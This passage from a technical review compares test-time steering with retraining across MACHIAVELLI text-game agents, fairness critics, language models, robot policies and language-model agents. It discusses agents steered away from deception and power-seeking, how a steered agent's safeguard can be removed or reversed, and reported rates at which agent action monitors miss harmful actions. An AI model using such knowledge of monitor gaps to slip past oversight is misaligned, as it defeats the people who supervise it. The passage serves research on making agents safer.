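Mujtaba and colleagues compared their steered agents with agents trained under an artificial conscience of this kind. The conscience penalizes three broad groups of behavior (immoral acts, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking), while each steered agent avoids only one narrow attribute. The table's last column averages the scores for the ten types of violation. The steered score for each type comes from the agent that targets it.

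| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Average of ten types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 | 98 | 109 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 92 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 89 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 71 | 79 |

The conscience agents keep 89% of the unsteered agents' lead over random play, while the steered agents at α = 0.2 keep 41% with nearly the same number of total violations. At α = 0.5, steering gives lower violation scores than the conscience agents on all ten targeted attributes, including 79 compared with 98 for deception. But each of these ten results comes from a different steered agent, while a single conscience agent per game produced all ten of its scores.

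In their conclusion, Mujtaba and colleagues claim that steering outperforms training-time policy shaping in ethical behavior. That is true if points don't matter, but not if the agents have to earn the same points. An operator could match the conscience agents' 27.65 points by using the unsteered agent in 81% of games and the agent steered at 0.2 in the rest. Total violations would be about 151, compared with 106 for the conscience agents, and deception would be about 132, compared with 98.

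The conscience agents are useful even to someone who cares only about deception. If an operator used the conscience agent for 42% of games and the deception classifier alone to choose actions in the rest, deception would average 79, the same as under steering at α = 0.5, but the score would be about 18.6 points instead of 15.6.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the conscience. Mujtaba and colleagues trained one agent per game with it and one without. The unsteered agents' scores vary widely between games, so a few badly behaved agents could account for much of the difference, and a second agent trained only for points might have behaved better by chance. Training several such agents per game would show how much chance matters. A closer comparison of the two approaches would also apply the conscience's penalty to the points-trained agents after training, so that the feedback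 model and the rule stay the same and only the timing differs.

Mujtaba and colleagues also combined the two methods by steering the conscience agents away from violations. The earlier training made almost no difference once the mixture rule was applied. At α = 0.2, the targeted scores averaged 100 for the conscience agents and 102 for the points-trained ones. Both averaged 93 at 0.4 and 79 at 0.8. With steering at α = 0.2, the conscience agents lost about nine points, and their targeted violations fell by about nine.

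### Fairness by steering and by training

Siddique and colleagues compared their fairness critic with retraining in three simulated domains. In *Species Conservation*, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, through actions such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. In *Four-Room*, it collects three kinds of objects in a maze. In *Harvest-Regrow*, it walks around a field and harvests four crops that grow back at different speeds. The "parties" are the species, objects and crops.

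In each domain, they trained agents for total reward with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and then steered them with the critic. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the welfare function that the critic estimates. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the parties' returns divided by the mean. The published values seem to be scaled so that 1 means one party gets everything, since the ordinary coefficient in that case would be 1.73 with four crops.

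Steering did best in *Species Conservation*. The steered agents had the lowest inequality under all three algorithms, and the rarer species did better than under either kind of training. The steered agents' total reward stayed competitive, and their welfare was similar to or higher than that of the fairness-trained agents.

The other two domains gave mixed results. Each cell below gives the values for the base policy, the steered policy and the policy trained for fairness, in that order.

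| Domain | Algorithm | Total reward | Inequality | Worst-off party's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest-Regrow | PPO | 700 / 804 / 483 | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 52 |
| Harvest-Regrow | A2C | 600 / 695 / 614 | 1.00 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Harvest-Regrow | DQN | 530 / 639 / 619 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.22 / 0.05 |
| Four-Room | PPO | 290 / 296 / 280 | 0.87 / 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.03 / 0.22 / 57 |
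| Four-Room | A2C | 281 / 269 / 257 | 0.66 / 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.33 / 2.8 |
| Four-Room | DQN | 286 / 287 / 286 | 0.75 / 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.25 / 0.24 |

Steering lowered inequality in all six cases, but the worst-off party never got more than 0.33. The gains went to parties in the middle. In *Four-Room* with PPO, for example, the figure for the best-served object fell from 263 to 208 and the middle one rose from about 27 to 88, while the third stayed near zero. This is a poor result for a welfare function that gives the most weight to the worst-off party.

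The way the critic looks ahead probably explains this. Reaching a neglected object takes several moves in the same direction. The critic estimates the value of the first move assuming the base policy will make the rest, but the base policy would turn back. Training for fairness can teach the agent the whole route, as it did with PPO. In *Species Conservation*, one action can affect a population directly, so the agent does not need a series of moves.

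With A2C and DQN, training for fairness barely equalized the crops. But the comparison may be unfair to training. Siddique and colleagues automatically searched for good settings for the reward-maximizing agents, but gave the fairness-trained agents the settings from one of their earlier papers. A2C trained for fairness in *Harvest-Regrow* still took almost everything from one crop, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of retraining. That domain also had only five random seeds.

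### Why total reward rose

In *Harvest-Regrow*, steering for fairness raised the total reward by 104 under PPO, 95 under A2C and 109 under DQN. The base policies had been trained to maximize this total, but since steering could still raise it, they must have been some way short of the maximum.

Under PPO, about 23 of the extra 104 came from the crop the agent already favored and about 80 from crops it had ignored. Both increases raise welfare because every party has a positive weight in the welfare function. The critic therefore favors a bigger harvest as well as a fairer split.

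The critic also has a larger network than the base policy, and it trained for 500,000 steps on top of the base policy's million. Its input includes the running totals, which show roughly how far a run has progressed, whereas the base policy gets only its position and what it has harvested there. Any of these differences could improve the harvest even if the critic did not account for fairness.

Steering with a second critic, identical except that it estimates plain total reward, would show how much of the increase is due to fairness. If this also added about 100, the increase would be ordinary policy improvement. In *Four-Room*, the totals changed by 12 or less, perhaps because those base policies had less left to learn. With a fully trained base policy, a fairer split would usually reduce total reward, although Siddique and colleagues present the higher totals as evidence that steering improves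 fairness without sacrificing efficiency.

### What each approach costs

The case for steering is strongest when there are many agents and many goals. Retraining would take 100 agents to cover ten types of violation in ten games, while steering needs ten agents and ten classifiers. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem for image generators, where developers must repeat the training for every model, reward and version.

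This advantage depends on feedback models that work with any agent. A deception classifier does, but the fairness critic works with only one base policy, because it estimates what will happen if that policy makes the later choices. Each new base policy therefore needs a new critic for each goal, so the number of training runs grows as fast as it does with retraining, though each run is shorter and can use recorded data.

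Steering also has a running cost. If retraining costs R, training the feedback model costs F, and scoring adds c to each decision, then steering is cheaper only for the first

n = (R − F) / c

decisions. Suppose the classifier already exists, retraining takes five hours of computing, and scoring takes a twentieth of a second on the same machine. Steering then stays cheaper for 360,000 decisions. That is plenty for a research trial but not for a product with millions of users.

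The size of c depends on how the feedback model processes its input. The classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI trials score one choice at a time, so a scene with four choices takes four passes for each attribute. The fairness critic scores all actions in one pass, but it has three layers of 256 units, while the PPO and A2C policies have two of 128 and the DQN policy has two of 64. Although described as "lightweight", the critic therefore makes up most of the steered system, with about 8 times as many connections between hidden layers as the PPO and A2C policies and about 32 times as many as the DQN policy.

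For language models, the extra computation can be considerable. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes that many methods query the reward model for every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies these calls as the main reason test-time alignment is slow. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) trains a reward model that developers can reuse with different base models. It has half the running overhead of an earlier method, emulated fine-tuning, but training takes slightly more resources.

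The methods also need different kinds of access. Retraining requires the agent's parameters. The mixture rule, the product rule and exponential reweighting need its action probabilities or action values. Best-of-N selection needs only samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) works in this setting, where the operator can see neither the parameters nor the probability of any answer, as is often the case for a customer who uses a model through a company's interface. The fairness critic also requires someone to record each party's rewards while the agent is running.

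Changing the agent's goal is much faster with steering than with retraining, but restoring the original behavior is easy with both if the operator of a retrained agent has kept the old parameters.

Whoever runs a steered agent can switch the steering off. This is convenient when the operator wants the agent to behave, but a weakness when only the developer or a regulator does, because anyone who copies the base policy without the feedback model gets the original agent. Retraining changes the parameters, so the change stays with every copy. This protects against someone who leaves out the safeguard, but less well against someone who deliberately steers the agent towards violations, as the trials with reversed classifiers showed.

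### Reward-guided decoding and fine-tuning

Researchers have compared steering and retraining more often in language models. In that field, steering is called *reward-guided decoding*, and a reward model influences the choice of each token or passage. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, or further training, which often uses the same kind of reward model.

In theory, steering and fine-tuning can lead to the same policy. Both can aim for an exponential reweighting of the base policy, which is the ideal result of fine-tuning with a penalty on KL divergence. Any difference in results therefore comes from how well each method approximates that ideal. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on models that produce images or molecules by gradually removing noise, describes this shared ideal and argues that steering is usually the more stable way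 to reach it. Fine-tuning has to change a whole generative model at once, which often fails when rewards are complicated, as in molecule design.

Both approaches also rest on the idea that judging is easier to learn than doing. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why fine-tuning works best with a separate reward model, since a reward model can't contain more information than the examples it learned from. Among the explanations they tested, they found the most support for the one that a simple judge is easier to learn than a good policy, and that reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that such a judge would rate highly. Steering uses the same kind of judge but skips the search, so it is limited to what the base policy offers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this limit fundamental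 for sampling-based methods.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, looked at how much of the benefit needs outside feedback at all. *Sharpening* means making a model's likeliest answers even likelier. It is a special case of exponential reweighting in which the score is the base policy's own log-probability:

π(a) ∝ P_base(a) · exp(λ · ln P_base(a)) = P_base(a)^(1 + λ)

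Sharpening makes an agent more likely to take the action it already prefers, whether that action is good or bad. If an agent chooses between attacking, lying and walking away with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, setting λ = 1 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

On two easier sets of math problems, sharpening at test time consistently improved models with three billion parameters and sometimes came close to fine-tuning on correct answers. On competition problems, with a stronger model, the same methods did worse than ordinary sampling, while fine-tuning still helped. Sharpening by training was unstable. One model reached 63.5% on Math-500, one of the easier sets, then fell to 19.6% because it learned to prefer short answers, which have higher probabilities. Fine-tuning the same model on correct answers reached 66.9%.

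The test-time methods in these experiments used no reward, so they aren't a comparison of reward-guided decoding with fine-tuning. But the experiments do provide a control that such comparisons need, because if decoding with a reward model beats ordinary sampling on easy problems, part of the gain may come from sharpening rather than the reward model.

*LLMdoctor* (2026) directly compares several reward-guided methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All of them start from the same seven-billion-parameter model. DPO gets one pass through the data with one set of settings, and most of the decoding methods get one setting each. The results depend heavily on these choices. For example, the method ARGS used a reward weight of 1.5 in the main experiments, but this had to be lowered to 0.4 to keep the text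 coherent when a small model guided a larger one. Plotting results across many guidance strengths would be more informative, because the best method can depend on the trade-off an operator accepts. In the MACHIAVELLI results, it changes with how many points the operator is willing to give up.

### Training and steering together

Steering can add to fine-tuning as well as replace it. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) applies guided decoding to a model already tuned with DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions, GPT-4 chose the guided answers over the tuned model's ordinary ones in 73% to 77% of cases. The paper's other experiments use one reward model to pick answers for best-of-N selection and another, trained on ten times as much data, to grade them, so a method can't get a good grade simply by exploiting errors in the model that picked its answers.

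This result contrasts with the MACHIAVELLI trials, where steering undid most of what training had achieved. One likely reason is that the mixture rule overrides the trained agent at random, in harmless scenes as well as harmful ones. Another is that the agents were trained without steering.

The second problem also occurs with safety filters, which replace unsafe actions much as shields do. Suppose the shortest path to a treasure requires the agent to kill a guard, and a longer path avoids him. An agent trained without the filter goes to the guard and keeps trying to attack him even though the filter blocks it, because its action values are still based on attacks succeeding. An agent trained with the filter learns that attacking fails, so it takes the longer path. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that a shield can force an agent into safe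 but inferior behavior, and tries to reduce this loss for shields added only at deployment.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that the loss is avoidable. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that replaces every action that could make a later failure unavoidable, and no others. An agent that learns the best policy under such a filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. This is because the filter never blocks anything a safe policy would do, so all safe policies, and only those, remain available during training. In simulated tasks, agents trained this way had no violations and performed as well as unfiltered agents or better.

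In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues extend the proof to two-player games in which both sides play safely. They tested this with four-legged robots that try to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so the win rate measures safety and skill together. In simulation, robots that trained and played with the same learned filter won more often than robots from eight other safe-training methods. In ordinary tasks, an agent can perform well while acting unsafely. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

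Steering can also be used only during training, so that none is needed at deployment. The tutorial on diffusion models describes *distillation*, in which a model trains on the outputs of its own steered version until it produces similar ones without steering. This removes the extra computation at each decision, but the steering can no longer be switched off. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, alter a model's internal activations while it generates training answers, so that it tries lines of reasoning it would rarely choose, and then reward the correct ones. Average accuracy on six visual math tests rose from 50.3% with standard training to 55.7%, with no steering during the tests.

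The proofs about filters do not apply to classifiers like those in the text games, which are far from perfect. Most of the choices the killing classifier flags involve no killing, so an agent trained with it as a filter would learn to do without many harmless actions. The harmful actions a classifier misses are a more serious problem. If some of them earn points, an agent training with the classifier has the incentive and the time to find them, whereas an already trained agent would take them only as often as it did before.

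## Robot trials

In the text games, steering discouraged the agents from making choices that had earned them points. Most robot trials lack this conflict, because the feedback model scores progress on the same task that the base policy learned. The gains in task success are often large. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raised success on six tabletop tasks from 60.0% to 82.5% without changing the policy. But ranking candidate motions helped little on tasks where the policy rarely proposed a workable one. Choosing a motion can also take longer than carrying it out.

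### How a policy generates a motion

Robot policies usually produce an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands that the robot carries out before it uses new camera images. In the trials by Yang and colleagues, a chunk has 400 numbers, with seven for the joints and one for the gripper at each of 50 time steps.

Most of the policies in these trials are vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to turn random noise into an action chunk. A *diffusion policy* does this in steps, with a network predicting the noise in the current sample at each step and the program removing some of it. A *flow-matching policy* also starts from noise, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the sample's numbers should change to become a plausible motion. Different starting noise leads to different motions.

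Feedback can be applied after or during generation. With *ranking*, also called best-of-N selection, the policy generates several action chunks and the robot executes the one with the highest score. With *gradient guidance*, the feedback model changes a chunk while the policy is still generating it. For each number in the chunk, the gradient gives how fast the score would rise if that number increased. Unlike ranking, gradient guidance needs a differentiable feedback model and access to the policy's intermediate steps.

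### One guided sampling step

Yang and colleagues guide a flow-matching policy with 450 million parameters, using a critic with only 2.7 million. Time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished chunk) in ten steps. In training, a partly noisy sample x is a blend of noise and a demonstrated chunk a:

x = t · noise + (1 − t) · a

The network learns to predict the velocity v = noise − a. Subtracting t · v from x removes the noise exactly, so at any step the policy's current guess at the finished chunk is

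â = x − t · v

The critic scores this guess rather than x, because it learned from finished chunks. Its gradient g, shortened to length 1 if it is longer, then changes the velocity:

v_guided = v − g / β

Here 1/β is the steering strength, and Yang and colleagues set β to 2.

Suppose a chunk is a single number, how far the gripper moves left. At t = 0.5 the sample is 0.8 and the policy predicts a velocity of 0.4, so the guess is 0.8 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6. The critic's gradient there is 0.3, so moving further left would raise the score. The guided velocity is 0.4 − 0.3/2 = 0.25. Each step subtracts a tenth of the velocity, so the sample becomes 0.775, compared with 0.76 without guidance. The policy then predicts a new velocity from 0.775, and can partly undo the change if the change leads towards an unfamiliar motion.

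### Trials with gradient guidance

Yang and colleagues trained the critic in *Guided Action Flow* on 40 recorded runs of the frozen policy per task, including failures. They then ran 40 guided and 40 unguided trials per task. With guidance, success rose from 57.5% to 92.5% at sorting parcels and from 70% to 85% at putting a bottle in a box. With changed lighting or an extra object on the table, success over 120 trials rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

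The robot trials included a kind of control that the MACHIAVELLI trials lacked. On three tasks, the critic's gradient was replaced with a random direction of the same length. Success fell 13.3 percentage points below that of the unguided policy, while the real gradient raised it by 25.0 points, so disturbing the policy doesn't explain the gain. On two tasks, guidance from a critic without camera images lowered success by 21.3 points compared with no guidance, and guidance from one without the robot's joint positions lowered it by 17.5.

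The size of the corrections is harder to explain. Guidance moved a chunk by only 3% to 5% of the typical distance between two unguided samples. A small correction may be enough when the gripper is closing on an object. But it is odd that a random push of the same strength caused a 13-point drop when the policy's own randomness moves the arm much further. Random changes to 400 separate numbers might make a motion jerky, whereas ordinary samples are smooth. Chance may also have played a part, and it would be worth repeating the trials with guided and unguided runs in random order.

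Other systems do not take the gradient from a critic. DynaGuide (2025) guides a diffusion policy with a model of the environment's dynamics. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write the feedback model as a short program. The system marks important 3D points on the objects, and the vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a scoring function for each, for example from the distance between the gripper and a drawer handle. The functions contain only differentiable operations, so the gradient is available without any training. While the policy generates a batch of chunks, the system also applies exponential reweighting to the unfinished motions, resampling them in proportion to exp(score) so that promising ones are copied and others are dropped.

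On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, VLS succeeded in 94% of attempts at moving cubes and 87% of attempts at operating doors, drawers, buttons and switches. Liu and colleagues describe these as 7.4 and 9.6 times the base policy's rates, which would put the base policy at about 13% and 9%. VLS also scored 15 to 25 points higher than DynaGuide and another steering method. On a second benchmark, with moved objects and changed instructions, VLS raised the average success rate from 23.7% to 36.8%. The gains ranged from 1 to 30.5 points, depending on the task group and the kind of change.

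On a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task, VLS raised the average score on familiar tasks from 50% to 69%. With a mug new to the policy, the score rose from 0 to 40%. These scores include half credit for grasping the right object, so 40% could mean eight complete successes or sixteen trials in which the robot picked up the mug but didn't put it on the plate.

Removing the gradient from VLS brought success close to zero. But gradient guidance did not help in *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared several methods on one frozen policy. Each method had 150 runs on each of 15 simulated tasks. The unsteered policy succeeded in 44.4% of runs, gradient guidance in 43.6%, and ranking 16 candidates in 58.6%. The paper also proposes its own method, which edits the policy's internal activations.

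Lei and colleagues found that the classifier used to compute the gradient had learned to predict success mainly from the scene. Like a harm classifier that recognizes violent scenes but not violent choices, it could be accurate without learning which motion is better. A second classifier, which received only the action, did no better, at 43.5%. The ranking runs used a different classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking is better in general.

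Yang and colleagues' critic responds to actions, but perhaps only coarsely. When they shuffled the commands within a chunk, the critic's score typically changed by less than the spread among four ordinary candidates, even though a shuffled motion would presumably be useless. Such a critic may guide tiny corrections reasonably well but large changes poorly.

### Trials with ranking

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto et al., 2024) introduced V-GPS, the early reference point for ranking. V-GPS learns a value function from recorded robot data, conditioned on the written instruction, and uses it to rank actions sampled from a general-purpose policy. RoboMonkey (2025) fits a bell curve to the sampled actions and ranks candidates with a learned verifier that evaluates one step at a time. *From Foresight to Forethought* presents FOREWARN, which pairs a world model with a vision-language judge.

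Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, use a much simpler score. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws the path the gripper should follow as a series of points on the camera image. The policy then samples five chunks at a time, and a program calculates where each would take the gripper in the image. The robot executes the chunk that stays closest to the drawn path. Because the vision-language model runs only once, scoring takes less than a millisecond and the robot keeps its control rate of 15 commands a second.

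They tested two policies on real robots, each on two tasks with 50 trials per task. Success rose by an average of 35% on the robots and 12.6% in simulation (both apparently in percentage points). All their verifiers, including a simple rule-based one, beat V-GPS on average in the simulated tasks. They judged RoboMonkey's one-step verifier suitable for small corrections but not for new tasks that require a plan for the whole motion. The drawn path never changes during the task, so it becomes misleading if someone moves the object.

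In Wang, Verghese and Schneider (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering*, the scorer is a world model combined with a value function. They first trained the world model on about 55 hours of recordings of people and other robots, then adapted it to the test robot with 50 demonstrations per task. The value function scores the predicted states and penalizes plans that lead away from the demonstrations. On four real tasks, including scooping beads and folding a towel, each system had 80 trials:

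| System | Successes out of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small diffusion policy | 37 | 46% |
| Same policy, ranking with a world model trained only on the demonstrations | 42 | 53% |
| Same policy, ranking with the pretrained world model | 60 | 75% |
| Large pretrained policy | 55 | 69% |
| Large pretrained policy, ranking with the pretrained world model | 64 | 80% |

The second and third rows use the same policy and selection rule, so the difference of 18 successes comes from the quality of the feedback model. If the two world models were equally good and the trials were independent, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

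The value function's training also affected success. On one simulated task, the base policy succeeded 77.8% of the time. Ranking with a value function trained only on the expert's states raised this to 79.5%. Adding states predicted from the policy's own plans, without the penalty for leaving the demonstrations, reduced it to 76.5%, slightly below the base policy. Success rose to 81.0% with the penalty, and to 88.0% with both the penalty and the pretrained world model.

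### RynnValue

In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two general-purpose scorers on the same frozen policy. One, also called RynnValue, estimates from camera images how many seconds remain until a robot finishes its task. Its training labels come from the timestamps in more than 7,000 hours of recordings, so nobody had to rate the attempts. The other, Robometer, estimates what fraction of the task is complete and was trained partly on comparisons of better and worse attempts. RynnValue's training data contained none of the test tasks, objects or scenes.

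The base policy generates each action chunk together with a short video of what it expects the camera to record. At each decision it produces four such pairs. RynnValue looks at the current image and four images from each predicted video, and scores the candidate by the time it would save:

score = seconds remaining now − seconds remaining at the end of the video

The robot executes the highest-scoring chunk, which takes about half a second, and the process repeats. For the comparison, Huang, Zhang and colleagues replaced RynnValue's estimate with Robometer's and left everything else the same. They tested each version on putting two pieces of bread in a basket and on moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula. With 20 trials per task, the rates correspond to these counts:

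| Version | Successes out of 40 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided policy | 27 | 67.5% |
| Robometer chooses among four | 29 | 72.5% |
| RynnValue chooses among four | 32 | 80.0% |

Robometer added 5.0 percentage points and RynnValue added 12.5. Both versions used the same policy, number of candidate motions and selection rule, and both spent extra computation on predicting videos, so the 7.5-point difference between them comes from the scorer.

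The gain over the unguided policy may not come entirely from choosing better actions. Ranking makes the robot wait for more than a second between chunks, and the arm and any loose objects can come to rest in that time. If these pauses affect success, their effect is included in both the 5.0-point and 12.5-point gains, but it should largely cancel out when the two scorers are compared.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of best-of-N selection depends on the scorer's quality. The experiment is well designed to test this, but the sample is small. If the two scorers were equally good, they would still differ by at least three successes about half the time. The difference of five from the unguided policy would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. *Latent Policy Steering* provides stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

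A benchmark score cannot replace more trials either. On a test of ranking whole attempts by quality, RynnValue's agreement with the correct order was 0.704 and Robometer's was 0.655, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Steering instead requires comparing four half-second motions that start from the same position. The predicted videos can also be wrong. The policy generates both the video and the commands, so even a perfect judge of videos could choose a candidate because its video shows a better outcome than its commands would produce.

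On both tasks, RynnValue's version came within 5 points, or one trial in 20, of a policy trained offline. The offline method, implicit Q-learning, estimates action values from recorded runs and then trains the policy to imitate the better actions more strongly. It weights each action by the exponential of its scaled advantage, up to a maximum, so the training target is close to exponential reweighting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues treat this policy as an upper bound for steering.

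That comparison is weaker than the one between scorers. They say their offline training starts from a different pretrained model, π0.5, so the two policies may differ in more than how they use feedback. The offline-trained policy's performance also isn't a true upper bound, since better training could improve it.

Their other experiments suggest that RynnValue is more useful for training than for steering. They trained a separate π0.5 policy for each task, with rewards shaped by RynnValue, and the policies succeeded in 100% of trials on the bread task and 90% on the steak task. Plain imitation with the same model had reached 70% and 25%. The average gain was 47.5 points, compared with 12.5 from steering, although the starting policy was weaker and had more room to improve. Training each policy took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, while steering required no further training.

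### When no good motion is available

Ranking can only choose among the motions it receives. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of this limit across six real tasks. The researchers added V-GPS, FOREWARN and their own system, VLA-Pilot, to the same base policy. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Unsteered | V-GPS | FOREWARN | VLA-Pilot |
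|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a mug | 54 | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| Handling a bag | 51 | 66 | 69 | 72 |
| Flipping a basket | 42 | 48 | 52 | 67 |
| Clearing a table | 17 | 21 | 30 | 63 |
| Clearing with two arms | 11 | 13 | 21 | 58 |
| Closing a zipper with two arms | 8 | 10 | 13 | 39 |
| Average | 31 | 38 | 43 | 62 |

V-GPS added 14 points on the mug task but only 2 on the zipper task. Li and colleagues plotted the motions the policy proposed for the zipper and found none that would work, even when they drew more samples.

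VLA-Pilot also starts by sampling and scoring, with 32 candidates. It then keeps mostly high-scoring ones, adds noise to them, and has the policy remove it. This produces variations on the best motions that still resemble what the policy learned. After ten rounds, the robot executes the highest-scoring motion. The method can therefore reach motions that the policy would rarely produce from scratch.

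V-GPS and FOREWARN learned from limited data, so poor scoring could also explain why ranking did badly. In simulation, the unsteered policy averaged 50% success. Steering with VLA-Pilot's scoring function raised this to 54% without rounds of variation and 65% with them, so most of the improvement came from better candidates.

Another advantage of VLA-Pilot is that it checks the result of a motion and can try again. Removing this feature lowered simulated success by 5 points, so second attempts may explain part of its lead over the ranking systems on the real robot. Li and colleagues don't report how many real-robot trials they ran, so the smaller differences in success rates are hard to judge.

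In Zhang and Shah's simulations, ranking helped most on the hardest task, stacking blocks, where the base policy succeeded 31.3% of the time. They suggest that a policy proposes more varied motions when it is uncertain, which leaves more to choose from. Four samples will include at least one workable motion about 76% of the time if 30% of the policy's proposals are workable, but only about 4% of the time if 1% are. Ranking should therefore help most on tasks that the policy can do but does unreliably, because there is little to choose between when the samples are nearly all good, as on easy tasks, or nearly all bad, as on the zipper task.

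Steering also requires the scorer to rank a workable candidate first. Ranking 16 candidates lowered success on two of Lei and colleagues' 15 tasks, from 39.3% to 31.3% and from 32.0% to 21.3%. In both, the experimenters had swapped object positions, and the unsteered policy often made the wrong high-level choice, such as picking up the butter instead of the soup. The scorer may have given higher scores to confident grasps of the wrong object.

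### How delay limits the choice

Each extra candidate takes time to generate and score, and the robot has to act before the scene changes. The reported delays differ by more than a factor of a thousand, partly because some cover only scoring and others cover the whole decision.

| System | Candidates | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shah, drawn path | 5 | under 1 ms for scoring |
| Wang and colleagues, small policy | 400 | about 100 ms for scoring |
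| Lei and colleagues, gradient guidance | 1 | 138 ms in total (134 ms unsteered) |
| Lei and colleagues, ranking | 16 | 1,075 ms in total (134 ms unsteered) |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues, RynnValue | 4 | 1,440 ms in total (150 ms unsteered) |
| Li and colleagues, VLA-Pilot | 32, varied over ten rounds | 2,410 ms in total |

Generating candidate actions often takes more time or memory than scoring them. In the RynnValue trial, generating the four chunks and their videos took 1.10 seconds, and scoring them took 0.33 seconds. Wang and colleagues could score 400 plans from a small policy, but memory limits allowed only 16 from a policy with 3.6 billion parameters. Gradient guidance adds very little delay because the policy generates just one chunk.

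Each chunk in the RynnValue trial lasts 0.53 seconds. Successful runs took 23.4 chunks on average, or about 12 seconds of movement and 34 seconds of computing, so the robot spent most of its time waiting. With two candidates instead of four, the delay per decision falls to about 0.8 seconds. If the delay keeps growing at the same rate, eight candidates would take roughly 2.7 seconds. Zhang and Shah found that their gains leveled off beyond eight candidates, so RynnValue's four may be too few to get the full benefit of ranking.

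Longer chunks would mean fewer decisions, but predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. In a simulated test by Wang and colleagues, steering helped with chunks of up to 16 steps but did worse than the base policy at 24. Distillation removes the delay. Zhang and Shah trained a policy on 656 successful simulated runs of its steered version, and its unsteered success rate at stacking blocks rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The average gain over four tasks was 9.7 percentage points.

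### Success and harm

Nearly all of these results are task success rates, so a collision, a spill or a scratched table counts only if it makes the task fail. The trials are good evidence that steering can make a robot more competent, but they provide little evidence about whether it can make one safer or more considerate.

A robot's success rate could improve while it does more harm. RynnValue's score favors whichever motion appears to finish the task soonest, so dragging a plate across the table can score higher than a slower motion that lifts it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues mention that later versions might also account for safety, energy and precision. Yang and colleagues leave limits on movement to the robot's existing software.

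Delay is also a safety problem. When the robot in the RynnValue trial finishes an action chunk, the image used to choose that chunk is about two seconds old. If someone reaches for the bread during that time, neither the policy nor the scorer can account for the hand until the next decision.

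## Trials with language-model agents

A web page or a folder of code usually stays the same while an agent waits, so a second model has time to check each step before the agent takes it. In a simulated web shop, a small scorer choosing among five proposed steps raised one agent's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61. On a set of simulated websites, an off-the-shelf language model used the same way lowered a stronger agent's success rate. Companies that sell agents mostly use the second model to block harmful actions, and in their own tests it misses between 1% and 17% of them.

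### Actions and tokens

For a language-model agent, an action is whatever the surrounding program carries out as one unit. It may be a click on a button, a command typed into a terminal, or a *tool call*, which is a request to another program, including its arguments. The model writes each action as a string of tokens, often after some reasoning, and the action affects the environment only once the string is complete.

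Scoring whole actions differs from reward-guided decoding, which reweights tokens. The commands `rm -r build`, which deletes one folder, and `rm -r /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer, are identical until the last argument. A feedback model that scores tokens has to estimate how a partial command will end, while one that scores finished commands can compare their effects. Token-level methods may also need deeper access to the base policy. For example, the method of Entesari and colleagues adds a vector to the model's hidden state before each token, so it requires access to the hidden states and the layer that turns them into token probabilities.

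Comparing whole actions by probability tends to favor shorter ones, because an action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, an action of four tokens has a probability of 0.66 and one of twelve tokens has a probability of 0.28. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) scores each available action by its average log-probability per token, which is the same for both actions in this example.

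Many commercial interfaces hide the full probabilities, so an operator can only sample several actions and pick one, or block an action and let the agent propose another.

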